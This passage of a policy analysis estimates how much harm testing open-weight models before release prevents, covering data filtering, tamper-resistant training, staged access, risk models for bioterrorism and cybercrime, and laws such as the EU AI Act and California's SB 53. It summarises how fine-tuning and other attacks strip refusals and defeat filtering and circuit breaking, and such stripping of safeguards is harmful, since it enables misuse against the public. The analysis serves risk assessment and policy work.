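An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues respond that someone who can find the right documents may not need much help from a model. This argument is more convincing for experts than for novices, who might find a paper but not understand it. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model without knowledge of a field might also be worse at searching for information about it, as people are, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

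#### Why the gpt-oss result was different

OpenAI also reduced the biology in gpt-oss's training data by using several biology datasets about half as much as it otherwise would have and reusing an older filter for hazardous material. This had no visible effect, since gpt-oss scored about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained without the same reduction.

The two studies tested different amounts of filtering. Halving the training data on a subject still leaves about five hundred mentions of a fact that appeared a thousand times, and a large model may need far fewer to learn it. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* was meant to remove the whole subject. The models in that study were also much smaller than gpt-oss-120b, and the researchers stopped training them once the unfiltered version answered half of the biology questions correctly. OpenAI's comparison was less controlled, because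 gpt-oss and o4-mini differed in more than their biology data. Together the studies suggest that thorough filtering can work and that partial filtering may achieve nothing, but they don't show whether thorough filtering works for the largest models.

One reason for doubt, according to Thinking Machines, is that a model with strong general reasoning may be able to work out what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies such as toxic language. They consider it an open question how useful filtering is against hacking, because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. Filtering could therefore have a fairly high m for biology and a low one for cybersecurity, where there is already more evidence of attackers succeeding.

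Retraining gpt-oss-120b on filtered data would cost about 4 million dollars in computing, assuming each H100 chip rents for 2 dollars an hour, plus under 1 per cent for the filtering. Retraining a larger model would cost more. A developer that won't pay for this can still filter the data for its next model. The test then reduces harm from that later release, but its m is zero for the model it examined.

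### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training could be a less expensive repair because developers can apply it to a finished model. The best-known early method, TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024), simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. Another method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing when a harmful subject comes up.

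Later tests of these methods have had mostly unfavorable results. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because two other research groups had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly. TAR also made the model's language less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. The likely cause of the poor resistance, according to Casper and colleagues, is that each method trains against a narrow range of attacks, so an attacker can use one outside that range.

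Circuit breaking worked better when added to filtering. It stopped filtered models from using dangerous passages that researchers included in their prompts, which filtering alone could not do. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with such passages, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together. They also taught a model false information about dangerous biology. This often raised its score on the questions, perhaps because even false text made the model more familiar with the subject.

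The results from 2026 give little reason to expect the models people use to do better. One red-teamer removed nearly all of Kimi K2.5's refusals for less than 500 dollars, and attacks in another study got past nearly all of Kimi K3.1 Pro's. Neither study tested a method designed to resist tampering, so the results describe released models and don't show how well such methods could work. For now, an assessor should give tamper-resistant training an m close to zero against anyone who can fine-tune a model or download someone else's modified copy.

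The same question applies to Moonshot's reduction of hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the company left exploit writing out of the model's later training, an attacker would have to supply that training. If it taught the skill and then suppressed it, brief fine-tuning might restore it. Someone could find out by fine-tuning the published weights on exploit tasks and checking how quickly the scores rise.

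### Delay and staged access

An attacker can't undo a delay by modifying the model. But the delay is temporary, so by itself it prevents at most a fraction d/t of the added harm, where d is the length of the delay and t is the wait for a substitute.

Staged access complicates this in two ways. Attackers may misuse the hosted version during the delay, and defenders may use the time to prepare. If g is the share of the usual added harm that still occurs while the model is available only as a hosted service, and k is the share of later harm that defenders prevent because of their head start, then

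m = (d/t) × (1 − g) + (1 − d/t) × k

The first part is the harm avoided during the delay, and the second is the harm avoided afterwards. For a two-week delay like that of GLM-5.3, with illustrative values for g and k, the results are:

| Assumptions | Substitute after 2 months | Substitute after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| No hosted misuse, no preparation | 23% | 8% |
| Half the usual harm continues, no preparation | 11% | 4% |
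| Half the usual harm continues, preparation prevents a fifth of later harm | 27% | 22% |

When a delay is short, most of its value can come from what defenders do during it. AISI has warned that defenders have only a short window before today's leading hacking capabilities become available without the same safeguards (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). A developer that delays releasing its weights but tells no one which flaws the model can find wastes much of that window. In biology, k is probably close to zero for a delay of weeks, because defenders can't develop a vaccine or change how companies screen DNA orders as quickly as they can repair software.

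The value of g depends on the hosted safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards allowed the model to attempt exploit development, so having to use Moonshot's service until the weights came out may have hindered attackers little. Moonshot could at least have watched for abuse and closed accounts.

Thinking Machines proposes a stage between hosted use and open weights, in which customers can fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's computers. This allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access, but the developer can still monitor customers and cut them off. The company says its stages won't automatically end in open weights, but it hasn't published the conditions under which it would stop. Without such conditions, staging only delays the release. Researchers are also studying ways to split a model between the user's machine and the developer's. These methods are slow, and Casper and colleagues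 warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden part.

A filter keeps working until the model has a substitute, so its effect can be expressed as a delay in release. Ignoring hosted misuse and preparation by defenders, a filter that removes half the added harm does as much good as holding back the weights for half of t. For an ordinary release with a substitute one month away, the equivalent delay is about two weeks, and a developer could reasonably choose to wait instead of retraining the model. For a release six months ahead of other open models, the delay is three months, which is longer than any developer in the table is known to have waited because of a test result.

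## Estimating the harm prevented

We can now put numbers into the formula V = p × s × c × m × h × t. We call an input measured if someone observed it directly, inferred if it follows from related measurements, and assumed if it is a judgement.

### Three hypothetical releases

This example shows how availability affects the estimate by varying only the model and keeping the test and the developer the same. In it, a dangerous release adds 100 units of harm a year, where a unit might be a million dollars of losses. The test catches 60 per cent of dangerous models, the developer acts on half of those findings, and acting on a finding removes 80 per cent of the added harm.

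An ordinary model is as capable as existing open models, and a leading model is six months ahead of them. A threshold model is the first open model past some dangerous level of capability, and no substitute will appear for a year.

| | Ordinary model | Leading model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of giving attackers something new (p) | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Time until a substitute (t) | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year |
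| Expected added harm if untested (p × h × t) | 0.17 | 10 | 60 |
| Share prevented by testing (s × c × m) | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Harm prevented (V) | 0.04 | 2.4 | 14.4 |

The test works equally well for both models, but it prevents 360 times as much harm for the threshold model as for the ordinary one. A thirtyfold difference in p and a twelvefold difference in t account for the whole gap. Availability therefore affects how much harm a test prevents. The real gap is probably wider, because a model past a dangerous threshold would also tend to have a higher h.

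None of these inputs is a direct measurement:

| Input | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| p | Assumed | The low value fits Epoch AI's index, on which several new open models scored below one already available |
| s = 0.6 | Assumed | Nobody has a set of models known to be dangerous on which to check a test |
| c = 0.5 | Inferred, weakly | Developers acted in two of three known cases |
| m = 0.8 | Assumed | Only thorough filtering or a long delay would achieve this |
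| h = 100 | Assumed | An arbitrary figure for comparing releases |
| t = 1 month, 6 months | Inferred | Open models have recently overtaken one another within one to four months, and AISI found them 4 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking |
| t = 1 year | Assumed | No recent open release is known to have had such a lead |

### Which input matters most

Because the terms are multiplied, doubling any of them doubles the result. An input therefore matters according to how far its true value could be from the one chosen. For the leading model, changing one input at a time gives these results:

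| Input | Plausible range | Harm prevented | Highest result ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 6 | 10 |
| s | 0.3 to 0.9 | 1.2 to 3.6 | 3 |
| c | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.48 to 4.3 | 9 |
| m | 0.05 to 1 | 0.15 to 3 | 20 |
| h | 10 to 1,000 | 0.24 to 24 | 100 |
| t | 2 to 7 months | 0.8 to 2.8 | 3.5 |

The ranges are judgements, based on evidence where there is some. The range for c is close to the statistical interval from the three known cases. The range for m runs from a short delay that defenders don't use to permanent withholding. The range for h extends a factor of ten in each direction, which is modest because the range in the invented fraud example was far wider.

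Given these ranges, h is the most important quantity to learn more about, and s is the least. This ranking assumes that a good test catches at least three in ten dangerous models. If the figure could be as low as three in a hundred, as it might be for a type of attack the tester never thought of, s would be more uncertain than m.

Developers can't control h, the most uncertain input, but they can test better, act more often or make more durable changes. A perfect test would raise V for the leading model from 2.4 to 4, and a developer that always acted would raise it to 4.8. The largest gain may come from raising m. If a developer delays release by two weeks and a substitute is six months away, m is at most about 0.08 and V falls to 0.24. Withholding the weights until a substitute appeared would multiply that V by more than twelve.

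### From single values to ranges

Combining all the lowest values and then all the highest gives results almost two million times apart, but it's very unlikely that every input lies at the same extreme. A more realistic calculation gives each input a probability distribution. Suppose the inputs vary independently and each is spread evenly over its range on a logarithmic scale, so that an h between 10 and 100 is as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. For the leading model, the approximate results are:

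- a median of 0.17 units
- a 90 per cent range from 0.008 to 3.9 units
- a mean of 0.9 units

The top of the range is about 500 times the bottom. The original answer of 2.4 is towards the top, mainly because an m of 0.8 is high compared with what developers have done so far. Uncertainty about h accounts for about half of the spread, m for a fifth, and s for only 3 per cent.

The mean is five times the median because a few combinations of high values produce very large results. V is an expected value, so the mean is the right figure, but it depends heavily on the top of each range, where there is the least evidence.

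The inputs are also unlikely to be independent. A developer may be more willing to act when the possible harm is greater. If there were an equal chance that h is 20 and c is 0.2, or that h is 180 and c is 0.8, their averages would still be 100 and 0.5. Multiplying those averages gives 50, but the average of the product is 74.

### Common misuse

Fraud, harassment and routine hacking happen often, and each act does limited harm. In the invented fraud example, a release added 2 million dollars of harm a year. With the inputs used above, testing would prevent about 800 dollars of fraud for an ordinary model and 48,000 dollars for a leading one. Even at the top of the fraud range, 54 million dollars a year, testing the leading model would prevent only about 1.3 million dollars of fraud, less than the 1.9 million dollars Active Site's laboratory trial cost.

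These figures assume that the test covers fraud. Most frontier tests cover help with weapons and advanced hacking, so their s for fraud may be close to zero. The usual fix, training a model to refuse, is also weak against people who use uncensored versions. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests. Even if every refusal stopped a crime, m would be only about a quarter.

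Some common misuse could still justify a demanding test. Suppose a new image generator is the first that lets anyone make convincing nude images of real people on a home computer, and it would add 1,000 victims in the year before a substitute appears. A tester who looked for this ability would almost certainly find it, so p and s might both be 0.9. With c and m unchanged, testing would spare 324 people. Casper and colleagues found no published tests of how the image and video generators they examined behave after tampering, so testing may be both valuable and rare in this case.

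Assessors can also check their estimates when harms are frequent. If a release was expected to add $2 million in fraud, they can compare losses before and after it, although a change that small would be hard to detect. The evidence for such checks is still poor. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes current knowledge as anecdotal. It cites a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack on a building. Such a claim may deserve investigation, but assessors can't use it to estimate how often this kind of misuse happens.

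### Catastrophic misuse

For rare disasters, h has to come from a risk model. The most detailed public one for biology is in Righetti's GovAI report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). It covers individuals or very small groups who might try to cause an epidemic, and multiplies six quantities: the number of people at each level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would get through the remaining obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

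Righetti then asks what would happen if AI let another 10 per cent of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. The number of capable people rises about elevenfold, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent. One reason is that, in the model, biologists with doctorates are more likely to try than other people, and they gain less from AI because many could already do the work. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and Righetti values the increase at roughly 100 billion dollars.

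Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, which imply about 6,000 extra deaths a year. The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected imply about 400, if an outbreak kills 100,000 people. Putting each figure into the formula as h gives these estimates of deaths prevented:

| Source of h | Extra deaths a year | Ordinary model | Leading model | Threshold model |
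|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from Parry and colleagues | 400 | 0.2 | 10 | 58 |
| Righetti's reviewers | 6,000 | 2 | 144 | 864 |
| Righetti | 12,000 | 5 | 288 | 1,728 |

The top and bottom rows differ thirtyfold, mostly because of the assumed death toll. Righetti uses a typical toll of 2.5 million, while the figure of 400 is based on the survey's minimum death toll for an outbreak. The estimates of how much AI would raise the yearly probability are much closer, at 0.9 and 0.4 percentage points.

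Righetti's central figures also appear to be medians from a simulation. Multiplying the central probability of 1.05 per cent by 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000 a year, not 14,000. Since calculating V requires a mean, 12,000 may be too low for h even if every input is right.

All three values of h describe AI in general, so a single open-weight release would usually add less. There is also no evidence that models have reached Righetti's threshold. Active Site's trial found no such gain, though it was too small to rule one out.

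The highest estimate is for the threshold model, where testing lowers the chance of an epidemic by about 0.13 percentage points, or 1 in 770. Even then, the test probably wouldn't save anyone. It could still be worthwhile, but no one could tell that from its record, because 769 times out of 770 it would appear to have achieved nothing.

Forecasters have also estimated the effect of precautions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25 per cent if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if governments also required leading models to be closed and protected against jailbreaks, and required companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. The baseline risk was 0.3 per cent, so these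 precautions would remove 89 per cent of the added risk. This figure can't be used as m, because it combines the effects of closed weights and screening and covers all leading models at once.

### Other published models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models of cybercrime, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The researchers asked experts how these factors would change if AI could solve particular hacking tasks, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges to show how the total varies.

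Nine of the 43 experts invited took part, and each had to make about 50 estimates to cover one ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, the model's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. A simulation can combine either set of estimates correctly, but it can't show which set is right.

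AI from 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, which the researchers attribute partly to AI tools hindering skilled attackers and partly to the language model giving ranges that were too narrow. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also found that no single factor explained most of the uncertainty, so better data on attackers alone, or on damage alone, would leave most of the uncertainty in the total.

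Murray and colleagues compare the risk with AI to the risk with little or no AI, so their results overstate h for a single release. But because their method ties risk to benchmark scores, an assessor could estimate h by running their risk model once with the new release's score and once with the score of the best open model already available, then taking the difference.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a similar subtraction for a hosted assistant. The developer estimates the risk without the assistant and subtracts it from the risk with the assistant and its safeguards in place. The safeguards reduce risk because users must spend time finding a way around them. With an open-weight model, once someone has published an uncensored version, users need only the time it takes to download it. The result is also the marginal risk of a single release, so to estimate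 what testing prevents, the developer would have to do the calculation for the release it had planned and again for the one it made after the test.

Two theoretical papers deal with s and t. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a series of tests on increasingly capable systems. It separates the chance of never detecting that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold from the average delay in detecting it. For open-weight models, a warning after the weights are published counts as a miss in s.

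*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) measures marginal risk as the delay that withholding a model imposes on each actor, given their substitutes and how well defenders are covered. The formula uses a single t for all actors, so it misses these differences. Withholding a model might delay a fraudster with a home computer by a year but a state with its own models not at all. Calculating V for each type of attacker and adding the results is more accurate.

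None of these models estimates c, the chance that a developer acts on what it learns from the test. Even someone who combined the best published work on harm, detection and substitutes would therefore have to guess whether the test changed anything.

### The cost of false alarms

A test can also flag a model that adds no danger. Let f be the chance of this, and let b be the benefit per year that users would lose if the developer withheld the weights. If the developer responds to every alarm in the same way, delaying the weights by d years has these expected effects:

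harm avoided = p × s × c × h × d

benefits lost = [p × s + (1 − p) × f] × c × b × d

Both lines contain c and d, which cancel out. Leaving aside the cost of the test itself, delaying is worthwhile if

h / b > 1 + (1 − p) × f / (p × s)

With s at 0.6 and f at 0.1, the three releases compare as follows:

| | Ordinary model | Leading model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are false | 89% | 40% | 10% |
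| How many times b the harm h must be | 9.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The test wrongly flags only one harmless model in ten, but so few ordinary models are dangerous that almost nine in ten alarms about them are false. A developer should confirm an alarm about an ordinary model before delaying the model's release. Confirmation matters less for a threshold model, because most alarms about those models are correct.

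Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. A lower threshold catches more dangerous models but also causes more false alarms. If it raised s to 0.8 and f to 0.3, the harm would have to be more than 19 times the benefit for testing to be worthwhile for an ordinary model, but only 1.25 times for a threshold model. A lower threshold is therefore easier to justify for exceptional releases than for routine ones.

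Lost benefits can include security. A longer delay might have left Hugging Face without GLM-5.2 when the company was under attack. Users who can't get a new model can often use a similar one, which limits the lost benefits as well as the harm. For an ordinary model, b may therefore be small too. But a developer that retrains a model after a false alarm pays the full cost even if similar models are available.

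Measuring f is as hard as measuring s, because it requires a group of models known to be harmless. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends that researchers document how effective and how burdensome an evaluation is, and compare it with the alternatives. Publishing false-alarm rates, where they can be estimated, would make such comparisons more useful.

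### Warnings and early changes

A warning to defenders can keep preventing harm after a substitute arrives. Suppose the developer of the leading model warns defenders about half the dangers its test finds, and their repairs prevent a fifth of the harm over the next two years. The warnings then prevent 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 40 = 2.4 units, as much as changing the release does. For the ordinary model, the same calculation gives 0.24 units, six times its V. These figures assume that defenders wouldn't have learned of the dangers from someone else, and that m doesn't already include their preparation.

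The expectation of a test can also prevent harm. If the developer of the leading model filters its training data because it knows a test is coming, p might fall from 0.2 to 0.15. That would prevent 2.5 units of harm before anyone runs the test. There would then be less danger for the test to detect, so its own V would drop from 2.4 to 1.8, but the total harm prevented would rise to 4.3.

How often developers respond like this is unknown, and some do the opposite. Axios reported that Z.AI specifically trained GLM-5.3 to get better at finding vulnerabilities, although *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes its skill with exploits as a by-product. An assessor should therefore report early changes separately from V and include zero in the range.

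### Checking someone else's estimate

A reader can find most of the weaknesses in an estimate of harm prevented by asking these questions:

1. Which decision depended on the test, and what evidence is there of what the developer would have done without it?
2. Does the harm figure cover one release or AI in general, and over what period?
3. Is the attacker the same throughout? An estimate is inconsistent if it takes s from a test that assumes a million-dollar budget and h from a trial with novices. Zhang's six attributes are a convenient way to check.
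4. Did the assessor compare the model with the best tools attackers could use, after equal fine-tuning?
5. Which inputs did someone measure, and which are inferred or assumed?
6. Does the estimate separate finding a danger from acting on it? If it has no c, it assumes that developers always act.
7. Does m describe the change the developer made, and would that change survive fine-tuning?
8. Has any effect been counted twice? Common examples are defenders' preparation appearing both in m and as a separate benefit, and an h that already allows for the chance that the model adds nothing.
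9. Is the headline number a mean or a median, and how much of it comes from the most extreme assumptions?
10. What did false alarms and delays cost the people who would have used the model?
11. What could show that the estimate was wrong? For fraud, it might be next year's losses. For an epidemic, it would have to be something that can be observed sooner, such as the result of a new uplift trial.

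## Judging a law that requires testing

The estimates above treat testing as one developer's decision. A law can also apply to that developer's rivals, set a minimum standard for the test and specify what a developer must do after a bad result, so it can change t, s and c in the formula. As of December 2026, laws do little of this for open-weight models, though the European Union is a partial exception.

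### What the law requires in December 2026

| Rules | Who they cover | What developers must test | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers anywhere that offer a model with "systemic risk" in the EU, open or closed | Systemic risks, including by adversarial testing | Yes, but the EU doesn't approve models in advance |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the main duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Catastrophic risks, by methods the developer chooses and publishes | Only if the developer's own published framework says so |
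| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | No general power to block |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Hacking ability, on a classified benchmark | No |
| China's Interim Measures of 2023 | Generative AI services offered to the public in China | Mainly content and data | Officials can suspend a service, but the Measures set no dangerous-capability test for publishing weights |

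The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of models above that threshold must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. Below the threshold, developers that publish their weights under a free licence have fewer duties than those that keep them closed. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, and can fine a company up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

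A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Developers that sign it agree to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to test it with as much effort as a realistic attacker would make. For an open-weight model, that standard arguably requires worst-case fine-tuning. *Beyond the Binary* explains that, because developers can't easily monitor open weights after release, the Code encourages them to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that build on the model.

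Signatories can skip independent outside evaluation if a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks they have good reason to consider acceptable. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on suitable benchmarks, and the signatory must foresee no new way for it to cause harm. Small increases have less room to add up under this rule than under DeepSeek's policy, which compares each model with the best open-weight model at the time.

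The Act has limited power over open weights because developers assess their own models and don't need approval to release them. If the Commission disagrees with an assessment after the release, it can demand that the developer withdraw the model, but by then people will have copied the file. The Commission could step in earlier, since developers must notify it when a model crosses the training threshold, but it would have to reach a judgement before the developer's chosen release date.

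California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk and how the results affect their release decisions. They must also publish a summary of each model's assessment by the time they release the model. The law doesn't say which tests to run or what score is too high, but the state can seek up to $1 million from a developer that breaks its own framework. A developer therefore risks a penalty for publishing the weights of a high-scoring model only if its framework promised to withhold weights above a stated score. Any developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance far beyond the state.

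SB 53 doesn't count information against a model if people can find it in similar form from a source other than an AI model. The law therefore uses a baseline from before modern AI, and a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's model provides the same information.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois both take effect on 1 January 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Illinois law also requires developers to protect model weights against theft and tampering, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. This requirement achieves little if the developer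 then publishes the weights.

The thresholds may miss important open-weight models. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which can each perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. Even if the chips ran at full speed throughout, they performed only about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold and less than a tenth of California's. The Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, but California's law has no such option. Training compute is also a poor guide to p, because a model that took a lot of compute to train may still resemble several that attackers already have.

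Federal policy in the United States makes testing voluntary. In June 2026 the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed agencies to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order states that nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. It doesn't name CAISI, which has tested several open-weight models, and it gives CAISI's parent body, NIST, only a consulting role.

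Even this scheme may not cover open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three people familiar with the plan who said it would not apply to such models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that open-weight models might face review later if they achieve a breakthrough in capability. Outsiders couldn't check either report against the text. The White House had finalised the framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

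A Senate draft bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls much weaker than another proposal, the FRONTIER Act. Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. A federal law that overrode state AI laws but exempted open weights would leave open-weight models less regulated than they are today.

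China's Interim Measures apply to both open and closed models but deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. The Chinese standards body TC260 has recommended that open-model developers work with open-source communities on clearer rules for disclosing risks and prohibiting dangerous uses, as Tse and colleagues report, but a recommendation can't by itself stop a release.

### What a requirement adds to a voluntary test

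A law that requires testing can reach developers that would not test voluntarily, including those whose models would serve as substitutes, which lengthens t.

Suppose a developer finishes a leading model in January, and six rivals finish equally dangerous ones, one each month from February to July. With the inputs used earlier for a leading model, a durable change such as thorough filtering prevents 0.4 units of harm for each month until a substitute appears. If the law binds only the first developer, the February model is a substitute, so t is one month and testing prevents 0.4 units. If the law also binds the next five developers, and all of them filter or withhold their models, attackers have to wait until July for a substitute, so t is six months and testing prevents 2.4 units.

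Wider coverage increases the value of lasting changes but not of short delays. A two-week delay prevents about 0.23 units whether the substitute is one month away or six, because the harm begins when the delay ends.

The six-month figure also assumes that every covered rival finds the danger and acts on it. If each does so with probability q, independently of the others, the average wait in months is

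t = 1 + q + q² + q³ + q⁴ + q⁵

| How the covered rivals behave | q | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Each runs its own test, catches 60% of dangers and acts on half of them | 0.30 | 1.4 months |
| The same tests, but the law makes them act 95% of the time | 0.57 | 2.2 months |
| A shared test that caught the first model also catches theirs, and they act 95% of the time | 0.95 | 5.3 months |

Extending the law to more companies achieves little if they test badly or ignore the results. A shared test helps because a method that has found a danger in one model will probably find it in similar ones. But if the test misses a danger in the first model, it will probably miss it in the others too.

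If the law doesn't cover a capable rival, attackers can switch to that rival's model. Another supplier can appear quickly. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible jailbreak. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Within days Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and, according to an article in Lawfare, marketed it on the promise of access without borders. Z.AI must have prepared the release before the order, and the timing doesn't prove that anyone switched, but people who had lost access could download an alternative.

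### Foreign developers, hosting sites and export controls

Fines work against companies that have assets or sales in the jurisdiction imposing them. The EU can put pressure on a Chinese developer that sells hosted access to European businesses, but it has much less influence over one that only uploads its model weights.

Governments can instead target the businesses that distribute or run the model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes measures the Trump administration was reportedly considering against Chinese developers, including making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models and putting Moonshot on the Entity List. That list restricts the goods and technology a foreign company can buy from the United States. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on it over distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs), according to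 *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

Hosting liability would probably work best for the largest models, because few people can run them at home and cloud companies are easy to identify and sue. Moonshot already requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement before they offer Kimi K3, so it has a commercial reason to know who they are. Hosting liability would prevent much less misuse of small models, which are the most downloaded and don't need a host once someone has saved a copy.

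A ban on downloading might also be unlawful. According to Sharma, this is why every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing, such as the order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Purchasing rules don't stop criminals, but they could encourage testing if governments bought only from developers that had tested their models.

A more basic difficulty with export controls is that American rules generally don't restrict information that its owner has made freely available to the public. A January 2025 rule on model weights, which the government withdrew that May, expressly exempted published weights. The June 2026 order to Anthropic concerned hosted models, and even there the legal basis was uncertain. One question, raised in a Harvard Law Review essay, is whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends its model a prompt and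 receives a reply. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic after three weeks, according to the security company Corgea.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain. Computing power is one such point, because developers need it to produce the weights they publish. In November 2026 the US government restricted remote access to advanced American chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that this restriction and American companies' own countermeasures have put serious pressure on Chinese developers.

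If these limits slow the strongest Chinese developers, t will lengthen for every open-weight model near the frontier. But chip controls hold back harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and they affect developers equally whether or not they test carefully. An article in Just Security accepts that export controls can buy time but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI. Another article, on controls on open models themselves, objects that these would destroy open access by forcing developers to check users' identities, and would do little about misuse at home. Just Security recommends judging each model separately.

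China could do more about this gap than any Western law. According to Sharma, Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of Chinese developers' most advanced models. The controls would keep the most likely substitutes from most of the world, whatever China's reason for adopting them.

### Does availability make testing pointless?

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep similar capabilities from malicious people elsewhere (Hall, 2026, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*).

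For most releases, the formula supports this view. In the earlier example, testing an ordinary model prevented 0.04 units of harm, so a law requiring an expensive test of every such model would waste most of the money. But somebody has to compare a new model with the existing ones to find out whether it is ordinary. Stoica also assumes that other developers' behaviour is fixed, and a requirement that covered enough of them could change it.

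The availability of equivalent models can also be an argument for testing the leading open-weight model, because attackers have no equivalent to it. In the example, testing the leading model prevented 60 times as much harm as testing the ordinary one. But the law may not apply to the leading model. Hall cites a Mozilla report which found that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. An American requirement that didn't cover Chinese developers could leave the best open model untested while the second-best was tested. The requirement would prevent more harm if an American developer regained the lead, or if Chinese developers accepted the same test to win American customers.

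A third argument for testing is that it would be useful even if it stopped no releases. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. According to the article in Transformer, outsiders have to take each developer's word that its release is safe if there is no common standard. With a required test and published results, governments could compare models, businesses could see what they are installing, and the public could see which developers ignore warnings.

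Critics could answer that testing after release provides much of this information without delaying anyone. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 did so. But testing before release gives defenders time to prepare. The June executive order created a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs, and it lets the government and developers choose trusted partners for early access to covered models. If the framework exempts open-weight models, defenders lose this time to prepare for the models whose safeguards attackers can remove.

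### What a requirement costs

The most visible burdens of required testing are the tester's fee and the wait for results. Both are harder on a small developer, which has fewer other products to sell in the meantime and may have no specialists in biology or cybersecurity. Revenue thresholds like California's protect small companies, but they can also exempt a small company that publishes a very capable model.

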